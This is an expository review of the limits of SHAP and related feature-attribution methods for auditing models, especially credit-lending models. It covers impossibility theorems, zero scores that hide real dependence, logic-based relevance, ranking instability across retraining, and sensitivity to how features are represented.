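Adding sensitivity to specificity can also understate the value of a one-sided rule. An auditor who flags a feature as used whenever its interventional score is nonzero has a specificity of 100%, but a worst-case sensitivity of zero, because some used features score zero. An auditor who never flags anything gets the same two numbers, even though every flag the first auditor raises is correct.

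Bilodeau and colleagues also averaged over simple models. One such family is *f*(*x*) = *ax*² − *x*, where *a* is drawn from a standard normal distribution. If the background has a mean of zero and a mean square of 0.6, the score and the slope at *x* = 1 have opposite signs for 30% of these models.

### Experiments on trained networks

Training might produce models on which scores are more reliable than the theorem suggests. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular datasets, including credit approvals and abalone ages, and three image datasets. They trained ten networks on each dataset from different random starting points and computed scores for 20 test examples.

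The researchers used the scores for two tasks. In the recourse task, they used them to predict whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output. In the spurious-feature task, they used them to predict whether changing the feature would make the output vary unusually widely. To determine the correct answers, they ran each network on 20 copies of an example, moving the feature by up to 10% of its range in either direction. They then tried 40 thresholds for turning a score into a verdict.

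SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Three local methods did much better on some tabular tasks: the plain gradient, which is the slope of the output at the example; SmoothGrad, which averages slopes at nearby points; and LIME, which fits a linear model to nearby outputs. But these three also failed in many cases, and no method clearly beat guessing on images.

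The recourse result is less serious than it looks, because the same failure can arise in a linear model. There, the sign of a feature's interventional score depends on whether the applicant's value is above or below average, so for a symmetrically distributed feature it gives the wrong direction half the time. Dividing the score by the applicant's difference from the average would recover the feature's weight, but the test used only the score. Some published work reads a positive score as advice to increase the feature, and the experiment is a good reason not to. It doesn't show that the trained networks were especially complicated.

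The spurious-feature result is more worrying. In a linear model, a large score tends to go with a large weight, so near-chance results on the spurious-feature test suggest that the networks' behaviour far from the example obscured the signal. The image results are weaker evidence about exact scores because the software blanked out groups of pixels, while the tasks concerned single pixels.

Gradients have an advantage on these tasks because they measure how the output changes at the input in question. Bilodeau and colleagues state that a gradient can detect local sensitivity perfectly if the neighbourhood is small enough. But one neighbourhood size can work for a class of models only if there is a limit on how sharply those models can bend, a condition their statement omits. Without that limit, a model could be flat at the applicant's exact value and jump very close to it.

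### Zero scores for every real applicant

Careful auditors usually average a feature's absolute scores over many records, rather than relying on one applicant, and discard features with small averages. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) showed in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* that a model can still depend on a feature whose average is exactly zero. Their example has two features whose values form a ring, though a smaller example is enough to show the same failure.

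Suppose a lender's model uses the type of loan and its term. Half of applicants want personal loans, which always run for four years. A quarter want car loans over two years, and a quarter want car loans over six. The model returns these scores, including for combinations that nobody requests:

| | 2 years | 4 years | 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car loan | 60 | 50 (never occurs) | 40 |
| Personal loan | 20 (never occurs) | 50 | 80 (never occurs) |

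Two car buyers who differ only in the term they ask for get 60 and 40, so the term matters. Yet the term's interventional score for the six-year car loan is zero, because the score averages the term's effect over the two orders in which the features can be revealed. The average output is 50. If the term comes first, the loan type is equally likely to be either, so the expected output is halfway between 40 and 80, which is 60, a gain of 10. If the loan type comes first, the expected output is 50, and revealing the term then lowers it to 40, a loss of 10.

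The two-year car loan gives the same result with the sign reversed, and for personal loans nothing changes. So the term scores exactly zero for every real applicant. By completeness, the loan type gets the entire difference, −10 for one group of car buyers and +10 for the other. An auditor using these scores would discard the term, even though it is the feature that separates the two groups.

The model's behaviour on six-year personal loans, which don't exist, hides the effect. Conditional attribution ignores such loans and gives the loan term a score of −10 in the same case. But conditional scores also miss some effects, as in the earlier model that subtracts one income column from an identical one.

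Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a way to restore the inference. The auditor lets each feature take any of its observed values independently of the others, and so also scores two-year and six-year personal loans. If a feature's interventional score is zero on *every* such combination, the model ignores that feature on all of them. In the example, the term gets a score of +20 on the six-year personal loan, which shows that the model uses it.

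For two features the proof is short. Setting the Shapley value of feature 1 to zero and rearranging gives

$$f(x_1,x_2)=v(\emptyset)-v(\{1\})+v(\{2\}).$$

The term $v(\{1\})$ depends only on $x_1$, and $v(\{2\})$ only on $x_2$. Averaging both sides over the background values of $x_2$ turns the left side into $v(\{1\})$ and the right side into a constant minus $v(\{1\})$. So $v(\{1\})$ must be constant, and the output depends on $x_2$ alone. The general proof uses the same idea but needs much more algebra.

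Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved that if an auditor shuffles each column of the data separately before computing the scores, a small average score for a feature implies that removing that feature has a small effect. This also holds for KernelSHAP, however badly it approximates the true Shapley values.

Zero scores can support a claim that a model does not rely on a feature, but only if they also cover combinations of feature values that no applicant has. Even then, they show only that the model's output does not functionally depend on the feature over the values in the data. With continuous features, no finite sample covers every combination.

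### What an explanation rules out

Günther and colleagues ask how far an explanation narrows down what the model could be, without choosing a particular claim to test. Before seeing the explanation, an applicant knows the prediction and perhaps the type of model. Afterwards, the applicant can rule out every model of that type that would have produced a different explanation.

Counting the models left would not work, because both sets are usually infinite. Günther and colleagues instead measure how flexible each set is by its Rademacher complexity:

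$$R_n(\mathcal F)=\mathbb E\Big[\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i f(x_i)\Big]$$

The complexity of a set of models measures how well the best-matching model in the set fits random labels. The labels $\sigma_i$ are +1 or −1, assigned by coin toss to *n* random inputs $x_i$. The complexity is high if, for almost any pattern of labels, some model in the set matches it. An explanation is informative if the models that fit both it and the prediction have a strictly lower complexity than the models that fit the prediction alone.

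An "explanation" that only repeats the prediction fails this test, even though it is accurate. A gradient passes if the model is known to be linear, because the gradient and one prediction together determine the whole model.

SHAP scores are not informative for decision trees of unlimited depth. An applicant's interventional scores depend only on the average output and on the outputs for inputs that share at least one exact feature value with the applicant. With continuous features, randomly drawn inputs almost never share such a value. A deep tree can therefore put each random input in its own tiny leaf, away from the inputs that affect the scores, and give it its random label. Because the leaves are tiny, a small adjustment elsewhere restores the average. Trees that match the scores can therefore fit random labels as well as trees that don't have to match them.

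For trees with a fixed maximum depth *K*, the scores are informative. Such a tree has at most 2<sup>*K*</sup> leaves, and some patterns of labels require every leaf, which leaves the tree almost no freedom in its average output. But the scores also fix that average, since by completeness it equals the prediction minus the sum of the scores. For some patterns these requirements conflict, so a tree can fit the labels and match the prediction but cannot also match the scores.

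Limiting tree depth helps less with ensembles. A boosted model whose trees have one split each is a sum of one-feature step functions. Günther and colleagues show that SHAP is uninformative for these sums too if the number of steps is unlimited, even though each score equals the feature's own contribution minus its average. The score describes only one point on the feature's curve, which gives no information about the rest because the curve can jump anywhere.

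"Informative" is also a weak requirement, because any reduction in complexity satisfies it. One of the positive results covers models that are constant on the cells of a known grid. With ten features and ten cells along each, it guarantees a reduction only when *n* is about ten billion or more. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not yet measure how much information an explanation carries.

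A score that fails the test can still rule out some models. A nonzero interventional score excludes every model that ignores the feature, even if the remaining models are just as flexible as before. Günther and colleagues write that one cannot deduce "any tangible information" from such explanations unless the developer vouches for the model's simplicity or the explanation's local stability, but that claim is too strong for exact interventional scores.

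### Relevance defined by logic

A third criticism comes from researchers in automated reasoning, who start with a precise definition of what matters to a prediction. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at the applicant's values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. It is minimal if dropping any feature would make it insufficient. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise. In *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023), Marques-Silva and Huang used this definition to argue that Shapley values can rank an irrelevant feature above a relevant one.

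The simplest example is in a later paper by Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*. With numbers chosen to suit a lender, it looks like this:

| | Low debt | High debt |
|---|---|---|
| Moved home recently | 30 | 30 |
| Has not moved recently | 90 | 10 |

All four combinations are equally common, so the average score is 40. An applicant who has moved recently and has high debt gets 30. The recent move is sufficient for this score, because the model gives 30 to everyone who has moved recently. Debt makes no difference to this applicant's score, so the move is the only relevant feature.

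The Shapley values give the opposite result. Knowing about the move alone lowers the expected score from 40 to 30. Knowing about the debt alone lowers it to 20, and adding the move then raises it to 30. The move's two contributions, −10 and +10, average to zero, while the debt's, −20 and 0, average to −10. A lender who used these values to choose the reason for refusal would name the debt.

Because the two features are independent, all three value functions give the same result here. The nonzero attribution to debt is still correct as a use claim, since the model does use debt for people who have not moved. It is wrong only as a description of what determined this applicant's score.

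Huang and Marques-Silva proved in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) that such reversals exist for yes-or-no functions with any number of variables. In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023), they reported misleading rankings for publicly available classifiers and answered an objection to their definition. Their examples still hold if explanations must have the smallest possible number of features, instead of just containing no feature that could be removed, because any feature that is irrelevant under the original definition is also irrelevant under this stricter one.

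*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) reviews examples with continuous features, including a continuous function with limited steepness, where again the only relevant feature scores zero and the irrelevant one does not. These examples answer the objection that many models are smooth, while tables and trees jump between values.

### The proposed repair

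Marques-Silva and colleagues blame the value function for these results and keep the Shapley formula. Averaging outputs lets the model's behaviour in parts of the input space that have no bearing on a prediction influence its explanation. They replace the average with a test of sufficiency:

$$v_a(S)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if fixing } S \text{ guarantees the prediction},\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

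The idea comes from the study of voting power, where a voter matters if adding them can turn a losing coalition into a winning one. Similarly, a feature matters here if adding it can make an insufficient set of features sufficient. A feature therefore scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant. In the example, the recent move scores 1 and debt scores 0.

The repair is awkward for auditors because the attributions depend on which output they explain. Suppose the pass mark is 60, and the auditor explains the refusal instead of the score of 30. High debt is now also sufficient, because it leads to a score of 30 or 10, and both are refusals. Each feature therefore gets ½. Debt moves from irrelevant to joint first, although the model and the applicant are the same. For numerical outputs, the auditor also has to decide how large a change counts as a different prediction.

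The new value function ignores the size of any change above that threshold. A feature that could move the score by 80 points gets no more credit than one that could move it by 2. This may suit asking whether a feature could change a decision, but it is a strange basis for claiming that a model relies on income more than on debt. A zero attribution also applies to only one applicant. Debt is irrelevant for people who have moved and decisive for everyone else, so claiming that the model does not rely on debt would require a zero for every applicant.

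Létoffé and colleagues know of no polynomial-time algorithm for computing the repaired scores exactly. Their tool, nuSHAP, estimates them from random orders of the features, with a guaranteed bound on the sampling error. But testing whether a set of features is sufficient requires reasoning about every possible input, which is too slow for complex models. For those, nuSHAP tests sufficiency only on a sample of inputs. An insufficient set can pass if the sample contains no counterexample, so a relevant feature can again score zero.

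The researchers compared the two tools' rankings on ten tabular datasets and a set of handwritten digits, scoring the overlap among the top five features from 0 to 1. They report essentially no correlation, which describes the larger datasets better than the smaller ones. The average overlap was 0.84 on the iris flower data, which has four features, and 0.05 on a dataset with 85. Low overlap shows that the tools measure different things, but not which one an auditor should prefer.

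### Whether bad cases are rare

Defenders of Shapley values can reply that developers train models on data and don't design them to defeat explanations. In the *x*² example, a randomly drawn input has no chance of being exactly 0.577. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* leaves open how common the troublesome functions are. Bilodeau and colleagues show that there are uncountably many counterexamples, but an uncountable set can still have probability zero.

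Auditors use thresholds, and scores near zero are much more common than scores of exactly zero. In the *x*² model, about 9% of inputs have a score between −0.05 and 0.05, and at all of them the slope has a magnitude greater than 1. An auditor who treated these scores as zero would call the output insensitive at inputs where it is changing quickly.

Another defence of SHAP is its track record. Létoffé and colleagues quote He and Shaposhnik, who acknowledge SHAP's limitations but cite its contribution to discoveries published in leading journals and the original paper's more than 34,000 citations. Létoffé and colleagues answer that popularity cannot establish rigour. The discoveries are some evidence that SHAP often points researchers in a useful direction, but they don't provide the bound that certification requires on how often SHAP is wrong about a new model.

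Rarity is also little reassurance to an auditor whose vendor might have something to hide, because that auditor has to plan for the worst case. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite earlier work by Slack and others, who made an unfair model look fair by choosing how it behaved outside the real data.

### Limits that restore information

The impossibility results assume that the model could be almost anything, but an auditor often knows more. If the model is linear and an applicant's value for a feature differs from the average, a score of zero proves that the feature's weight is zero, so a single score can certify that the model does not rely on that feature.

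Knowing that the output never falls as a feature rises can also help. If an applicant's value for that feature is at least as high as any in the background data, every comparison in the interventional formula is zero or positive, so nothing can cancel. A score of zero then means that replacing the applicant's value with any background value didn't change the output in any of the hybrids. This doesn't fully exclude reliance on the feature, because the hybrids don't cover every possible input, but the cancellation that hid the loan term can no longer occur.

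Not every limit works, and Bilodeau and colleagues note that their theorem still holds when all the models obey a limit on steepness. This is because a score of zero never required a slope steeper than 1 in the table of made-to-order models, so a limit of 1 would still allow the rising, flat and falling models. For gradients, Günther and colleagues need a limit on how fast the slope itself can change. They also show that a gradient becomes informative if the developer vouches that the explanation varies only slowly around the applicant, but they prove no such result for SHAP.

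These limits are themselves facts about the model that someone has to establish. An auditor with the model file can read a tree's depth from it, but one with only query access has to trust the vendor or test the model directly.

### A different question

The most basic reply is that Shapley values are meant to divide up the difference between a prediction and the average, not to predict the effect of a small change. At *x* = 0.577 there is no difference to divide, so zero is the right answer. On this view, the theorem shows only that Shapley values are a poor way to predict the effect of a small change.

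Günther and colleagues consider the related objection that a local explanation need only give the rationale for one decision. They reply that the algorithms compute explanations by probing the model on other inputs, so the explanations inevitably reflect its behaviour there. They also doubt that anyone could judge an explanation algorithm by looking at each explanation in isolation.

A comparison with the average has legitimate uses, and the CFPB accepts it as one way to choose the reasons for a refusal. In the example of the recent move, debt accounts for the applicant's score being 10 points below average, if one accepts Shapley's way of averaging over orders. The lender could truthfully report that. But an applicant who took the notice as advice and paid off the debt would still score 30.

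## Retrained models and correlated features

The discussion so far has covered a single fixed model, but lenders retrain their models. Suppose an auditor finds that a lender's current model relies on income more than on debt. If the lender then trains a replacement on the same records, with the same software but a different random seed, the auditor's finding may not hold for the replacement, even if both models predict defaults equally well.

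Researchers call the set of models that fit the same data about equally well the Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. For a class of models $\mathcal F$ and an average prediction error *L*, it is

$$R_\varepsilon=\{f\in\mathcal F : L(f)\le L^*+\varepsilon\},$$

where *L*\* is the lowest error in the class and ε is the extra error that still counts as "about equally well". Somebody has to choose both $\mathcal F$ and ε. Models that agree on every real record, like those built on the lender's two income columns, are an extreme case. Members of the set usually disagree slightly about some applicants.

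### How a seed picks a feature

Gradient boosting adds trees one at a time and fits each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones. The software often trains each tree on a random sample of the rows or columns, determined by the seed. If salary and total income are nearly equal, either can be used for the first split. The tree uses whichever separates the outcomes slightly better in its sample, so the choice depends on the seed.

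Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) argue in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* that later trees tend to reuse whichever correlated feature the first tree picked. The first tree removes part of the signal that both features carry, and what remains, on their account, fits the first feature slightly better. As a result, most of the SHAP score ends up on that feature.

Their worked example gives little support to the second half of this account. It uses two features, *A* and *B*, with correlation ρ, an outcome that depends only on *A*, and boosting steps that each fit a straight line to one feature. After a first step on *A*, another step on *A* reduces the error 1/ρ² times as much as a step on *B* would, or 1.23 times when ρ is 0.9. But that ratio was the same before the first step, because the outcome depends only on *A*. If the outcome depends equally on both features, a step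 on *A* makes *B* the better choice next, and the procedure alternates between them. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge this alternation and attribute the bias in real ensembles to threshold splits, deeper trees and column sampling.

The evidence for the mechanism is therefore experimental. Caraker and colleagues simulated data with groups of five equally important features. As they added trees to a single boosted model, the top feature's share of its group's importance grew. When they divided the same number of trees among independently trained models and averaged the importance scores, the share stayed flat.

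They also measured how well rankings survive retraining. They simulated 5,000 records with fifty features in ten groups, repeated this 50 times for each correlation level, and calculated the average rank correlation between the resulting importance rankings:

| What they explained | Correlation within groups: 0 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tuned model | 0.972 | 0.958 | 0.952 |
| One model with about 15,000 trees | 0.955 | 0.938 | 0.927 |
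| Average over models with different seeds | 0.975 | 0.978 | 0.980 |

The very large model was the least stable, as the hypothesis predicts. But it was already the least stable at a correlation of zero, where no features share a signal, and its predictions were less accurate than the other models'. Something other than correlation must therefore explain part of the gap in stability.

The differences in the table are small, but they can be much larger in real data. In a dataset on breast tumours, 21 pairs among the 30 features have correlations above 0.9, because radius, perimeter and area all measure size. There the rank correlation between retrained models was only 0.376, and averaging scores over models with different seeds raised it to 0.862. (Each retraining of the single model also repeated the search for the best settings, so more than the seed changed.)

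If XGBoost trains every tree on all the rows and columns, it produces the same model whatever the seed. But the order of features can still change when the training records change. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) fixed the seed and trained 50 models on different 80% samples of the records. The order of 45 feature pairs was unstable, compared with 67 when they kept the records fixed and let XGBoost sample rows at random. A lender whose records change every month gets this kind of variation when it retrains its model.

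### The theorem

*The Attribution Impossibility* is mainly about a theorem. It concerns three properties that one might want from a ranking of features:

- A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever the first has the larger attribution in that model.
- It is stable if it stays the same for every model under consideration.
- It is complete if it orders every pair of features. (This has nothing to do with the completeness property of Shapley values, which concerns their sum.)

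**If two models rank some pair of features in opposite orders, no ranking can be stable, complete and faithful to both models.** Suppose income has the larger attribution in one model and debt has the larger attribution in the other. A complete ranking must put one first, say income. A stable ranking must then also put income first for the second model, where debt has the larger attribution, so it is not faithful to that model. The same argument applies if the ranking puts debt first.

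The proof doesn't rely on any property of Shapley values, trees or correlation, and it has been verified in the proof checker Lean. Its conclusion is very close to its assumption, since a single list can't match two lists that disagree. An auditor needs to know how often good models disagree, and about which features.

Caraker and colleagues show that when two features play identical roles, differences in how they rank across retrained models are unavoidable. If swapping the features leaves the distribution of the data unchanged, and the training software treats both features the same way, training is as likely to produce a given model as the same model with the two features' roles swapped. Unless the two attribution scores are exactly equal, each feature therefore ranks higher with probability one half, and any fixed ranking is wrong for about half the models.

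Real features are seldom interchangeable, and correlation alone does not make a ranking unstable. In the tumour data, the largest perimeter and the largest area have a correlation of 0.98 and similar importance, and their order flipped in 48% of comparisons between models. Mean area and mean concave points have a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, and their order flipped in 2% of comparisons.

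The theorem still applies to conditional scores when features play identical roles. The continuity theorem limits how much this matters, since two features that swap ranks between similar models probably had nearly equal scores in both. Caraker and colleagues tested the conditional alternative with the SHAP package's interventional mode, which doesn't compute conditional scores, so their experiment provides little evidence about them.

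### How lopsided a boosted model becomes

For gradient boosting, *The Attribution Impossibility* also predicts how unequal the scores of two interchangeable features will be. The prediction rests on two assumptions. The first is that a feature's average absolute score is proportional to the number of splits that use it. The second concerns the division of splits between the feature picked first and its rival. Once the model has used the first feature, the second can add only the part that the first doesn't predict, which has variance 1 − ρ². The authors therefore assume that the two features' split counts are in the ratio of 1 to 1 − ρ². By the first assumption, their scores have the same ratio:

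$$\frac{\varphi_{\text{first}}}{\varphi_{\text{other}}}=\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}.$$

The ratio is 5.3 at a correlation of 0.9 and grows without limit as the correlation approaches 1. Caraker and colleagues counted the splits in trained XGBoost models to check the second assumption:

| | Correlation 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 1.33 | 5.26 | 10.26 |
| Trees with one split | 1.32 | 1.99 | 2.16 |
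| Trees of depth 3 | 1.26 | 1.30 | 1.32 |
| Trees of depth 6 | 1.67 | 1.90 | 2.03 |
| Trees of depth 10 | 2.25 | 2.49 | 2.62 |

The formula fails badly at high correlations, where it was supposed to matter most. The authors explain that a single split captures only part of a feature's signal. For a normally distributed feature, the best split captures 2/π of the variance, or about 64%. They replace the formula with 1/(1 − αρ²), where α is the captured share, and estimate α at 0.60 for trees with one split. The new formula fits those trees well, but at that α the ratio can never exceed 2.5, whereas the original formula let it grow without limit.

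The first assumption also holds only roughly. The average score per split varied between features, with a standard deviation of 35% of the mean for trees with one split and 66% for trees of depth 6. The Lean proof shows that the formula follows from the assumptions, but not that XGBoost satisfies them. The theorem itself needs neither assumption.

The lasso, a form of linear regression that sets many weights to zero, tends to keep one of two nearly identical features and drop the other, which makes the ratio infinite. The trees in a random forest do not depend on one another, so the authors expect the ratio to approach 1 as the forest grows.

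### The survey of 77 datasets

To find out how common unstable rankings are, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 XGBoost models with different seeds on each of 77 public datasets. They looked at every pair of features with a correlation above 0.5. They counted a dataset as unstable if, for at least one of these pairs, 3 or more of the 20 models disagreed with the majority about which feature ranked higher. Of the 77 datasets, 52 (68%) were unstable. The figure was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for the rest.

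Their introduction describes this result as the "most important feature" changing in 68% of datasets, but the survey did not measure that. A dataset counted toward the 68% if it had at least one unstable pair of features, even if those were the two least important features in the table.

They also call 68% a lower bound, since 20 models will often miss a pair that flips in just over a tenth of all retrainings. But wrongly flagged pairs add up when a dataset has many pairs. By their calculation, a pair that only 5% of models rank against the majority has a 7.5% chance of being flagged. A dataset with twenty such pairs would count as unstable 79% of the time if the pairs were independent. This may partly explain why nearly all the wide datasets failed. The survey is good evidence against trusting a complete ranking from one model, but it doesn't show how often the top few places change.

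A more relevant test for lenders simulated 10,000 loan applications with five correlated kinds of income, such as salary, bonus and overtime, and three unrelated features. Across 25 retrained models, the main reason for refusal varied for 43% of the 6,602 refused applicants. The most common swap was between salary and bonus, which an applicant might not care about. In real data from LendingClub, however, no correlated pair was unstable. Age and length of credit history have a correlation of 0.86, but age was about three times as important in the models, so their order never changed.

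### Averaging over 25 models

Since no ranking can have all three properties, Caraker and colleagues propose giving up completeness. Their method, DASH, trains about 25 models independently, computes SHAP scores for each and averages them. It reports features as tied when the average cannot separate them. The full version also varies the training settings and selects a diverse set of models. In simulations with linear outcomes, the full version worked no better than changing only the seed, but it did better on the tumour data, raising the rank correlation to 0.925.

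Let Δ be the average gap between two features' scores and σ the standard deviation of that gap from model to model. If the gap is normally distributed, an average over *M* models gets the order wrong with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Delta\sqrt M}{\sigma}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. To bring this below 5%, *M* must be at least 2.71 σ²/Δ². For the perimeter and area of the tumours, Δ/σ is about 0.15, so the order requires about 120 models.

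The paper's test on this pair looks more favourable than that. The flip rate was 45% for single models, 30% for averages over 25 and zero for averages over 50. But the test used only 50 models in total, so there was only one average over 50 and no other to compare it with. The formula implies that a fresh average over 50 models would still have the order wrong about 14% of the time. For interchangeable features, Δ is zero and averaging over more models never settles the order, so the method needs to allow ties.

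The auditor divides the average gap by its standard error and reports a tie if the result is below 1.96. Two features can therefore be tied after 25 models and ranked after 200, so a tie doesn't show that they matter equally.

A gap that passes the test also proves less than the paper suggests. The paper puts the flip rate for such a pair at no more than 2.5%, apart from a correction it does not calculate. But with 25 models, a result of exactly 1.96 means that the gap is 0.39 standard deviations, and by the paper's formula 35% of individual models then rank the pair the other way. The test establishes the order of the averages, but it can leave considerable doubt about the order in any particular model, including the one the lender uses.

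### Which model an average describes

The main objection to averaging is that when a ranking changes after retraining, the model may have changed too, and both rankings may be correct. With the lender's two identical income columns, the interventional scores were −18 and −2 in one model and −2 and −18 in the other. The average is −10 for each column, which equals the conditional scores here but describes neither model. That average would mislead an applicant who wanted to know how much correcting an error in one column would help.

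Caraker and colleagues accept much of this. They write that a ranking from one model can be faithful to that model without being replicable, and that DASH aims to explain what a class of models learns. Their paper on first-mover bias recommends DASH as an offline check on a deployed model's scores. But they also describe a SHAP-based audit for proxy discrimination as a coin flip when the proxy and another feature are correlated and equally important. Two auditors with the same model file and background data will compute the same interventional scores, so the randomness arises earlier, when the lender trains the model.

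Averaging also weakens claims that a model uses a feature. A nonzero average of exact interventional scores proves only that at least one of the 25 models uses the feature. In one simulation, two features had a correlation of 0.9, and only one of them affected the outcome. The irrelevant feature got 6.8% of the total importance in single tuned models, 7.4% after averaging over seeds and 8.9% with the full DASH method. At a correlation of 0.95, DASH gave it 17.3%.

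The objection matters legally for credit refusals in the United States, because the lender's reasons must describe the factors "actually considered or scored". *The Attribution Impossibility* suggests telling a refused applicant that income and debt-to-income ratio are jointly the main risk factors, based on an average over 25 models. But 24 of those models never scored the applicant. If the deployed model relied almost entirely on income, the joint statement would describe the decision inaccurately, even if it was reproducible.

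In *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) treat stability as a requirement in its own right. They propose an index equal to 1/(1 + *d*), where *d* is the expected change in the scores after a small change such as retraining. They say the index should complement tests of faithfulness. It could not replace them, because a method that ignored the model and gave every feature the same score would get a perfect 1.

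### Ranges instead of averages

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici proposed a different way to handle many good models in *All Models Are Wrong, but Many Are Useful* (2019). They measure a model's reliance on a feature by taking that feature's value from another randomly chosen person and seeing how much the prediction error grows:

$$MR_j(f)=\frac{\text{expected error with feature } j \text{ taken from someone else}}{\text{expected error on real records}}.$$

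Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest value of $MR_j$ over the whole Rashomon set.

Suppose the outcome is a person's income plus unpredictable noise, both with variance 1, and the models are weighted averages of two identical income columns. With weight *a* on the first column, a model's expected squared error is 1 on real records and 1 + 2*a*² when the first column's value is taken from another person's record. Every *a* between 0 and 1 predicts equally well on real records, so the range for each column runs from 1 to 3. This tells an auditor that a good model could ignore either column if it used the other. If the file had only one income column, every good model would have to use it, and the range would shrink to the single value 3.

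Unlike an average, the range also bounds the deployed model's reliance, even if the auditor never sees the model. The lender's model only has to belong to the class and predict within ε of the best. However, the range can be wide. It includes models that training would almost never produce, and its two ends can be hard to find for complicated classes.

The measure can miss a feature that a model uses, because it tracks errors and not outputs. Suppose a model adds points for applicants born on odd days of the month, and birthdays are unrelated to default or to any other feature. Swapping birthdays at random among applicants leaves the expected error unchanged, so the model's reliance on birthday is exactly 1, the same as if it ignored birthdays. A value of 1 therefore can't certify that a model doesn't use a feature.

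Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*, also report ranges, but they consider much smaller changes to a single model. They keep every split in a tree and ask how far the SHAP scores could move if a few more training records arrived with unknown outcomes. A leaf in which 20 of 60 patients have diabetes predicts a probability of 0.333. One extra patient would change that to 20/61 (0.328) without diabetes or 21/61 (0.344) with it. Because a tree's SHAP scores are weighted sums of its leaf values, the lowest and highest possible scores are quick to compute, even when the extra records may fall in whichever leaves change the scores most.

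In one example from Zhu and colleagues, a tree predicts that a patient does not have diabetes. With two extra records, the size of the score lies between 0.133 and 0.141 for blood glucose, 0.122 and 0.135 for body mass index, and 0.053 and 0.073 for age. The intervals for blood glucose and body mass index overlap, so they do not rank one above the other and report only that both matter more than age.

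This comparison is more cautious than necessary because the lowest score for glucose and the highest for body mass index may require different leaf values, which cannot both hold at once. Zhu and colleagues point out that one should instead bound the difference between the two scores under the same leaf values, but they use the simpler comparison in their experiments.

The fixed splits are a more serious limit. If a tree splits on the first of two identical income columns and never on the second, the second column's interventional score is zero for any leaf values, so its interval runs from zero to zero. A retrained tree could just as well split on the second column and give the first a score of zero. The interval does not account for this change because it measures only uncertainty about the leaf values, so it cannot replace retraining.

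### Which claims have to survive retraining

A claim about a particular model doesn't have to hold after retraining. If a pair of inputs proves that the deployed model uses age, that finding stands whatever the next model does. The same is true of a finding that the deployed model ignores age, and of the reasons for a refusal it has already issued. Even a ranking claim can be correct about this month's model if it turns out to be wrong about next month's. These findings don't carry over when the lender replaces the model, so an audit report should identify the exact version audited.

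Stability across retraining matters when a claim is about more than one trained model. A regulator who approves a lender's training procedure is vouching for models that don't exist yet. A medical researcher who writes that tumour area predicts cancer better than perimeter is making a claim about tumours, which a result that depends on the random seed can't support. A bank that monitors its feature rankings for changes also needs to know how much they vary when only the seed changes.

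If the lender removes age from the inputs, no retrained model can functionally depend on it, though other features may still carry information about age. No similar step guarantees that a feature ranking will stay the same after retraining, so the auditor has to retrain the model repeatedly and count how often the ranking changes. If income ranks above debt in all of 25 independent retrainings, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence only that the order reverses in less than about 11% of retrainings. Lowering that bound below 5% takes 59 retrainings without a reversal, and the result covers only the records and settings that the auditor used.

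## How the choice of features changes the result

A feature's rank can depend on whether the analyst lists income as one feature or splits it into salary and bonus, even when every applicant's credit score stays the same. The Shapley formula divides the difference between a prediction and the average prediction among the listed features, treating each as a separate player.

Take the linear lender from earlier, whose score is 40, plus one point for each thousand of income, minus two for each thousand of debt. A second lender uses the same formula, but its form asks for salary, bonus and rental income separately. Its model adds one point for each thousand of any of them. The same person applies to both (amounts in thousands):

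| Column | Applicant | Average | Attribution, first lender | Attribution, second lender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 30 | 50 | −20 | |
| Salary | 24 | 32 | | −8 |
| Bonus | 4 | 11 | | −7 |
| Rental income | 2 | 7 | | −5 |
| Debt | 15 | 10 | −10 | −10 |

The first lender would name income as the main reason for a refusal, and the second would name debt. Implementation invariance does not prevent this, because it applies only to models that take the same inputs. In a model with more features, three income columns could also take three of the four places on a refusal notice and displace some other factor.

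Duplicate columns have a similar effect. Suppose the file lists total income three times and the model reads the average. Each copy gets about −6.7, so all three rank below debt. If the model reads only one copy, that copy gets the full −20, unless the auditor uses the conditional rule, which splits the credit equally among the copies, as it did for two identical columns. Miroshnikov and colleagues warn that informative features can fall to the bottom of a ranking in this way, while less useful features move up because they are independent of the rest.

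### Age bands and racial categories

Analysts routinely make such choices when they prepare data. They group ages into bands, merge small categories, and use one-hot encoding, which splits a feature such as region into yes-or-no columns, one for each value. A model of lung cancer risk might have separate columns for "smoker" and "non-smoker", and an explanation could then attribute a low risk to both.

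Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, measured the effect of such choices on XGBoost models. They used two datasets from a 2018 US census survey of Virginia. The first has eight features for 46,144 people and is used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. The second has 16 features for 25,524 people and is used to predict whether someone has public health insurance.

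In one experiment on income data, researchers grouped ages into bands, trained a new model on the banded data, and compared age's attribution rank for each person with its rank under exact ages. With five or ten bands, age moved by as much as 20 places for some people. Where age had been the top feature, it often fell by three to five places. With finer bands, age had a higher average attribution score and was the top feature for more people.

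In a dataset with eight features, a feature can move 20 places in the ranking only if the ranking lists each one-hot column separately. So the largest figure in the study depends on what counts as a feature.

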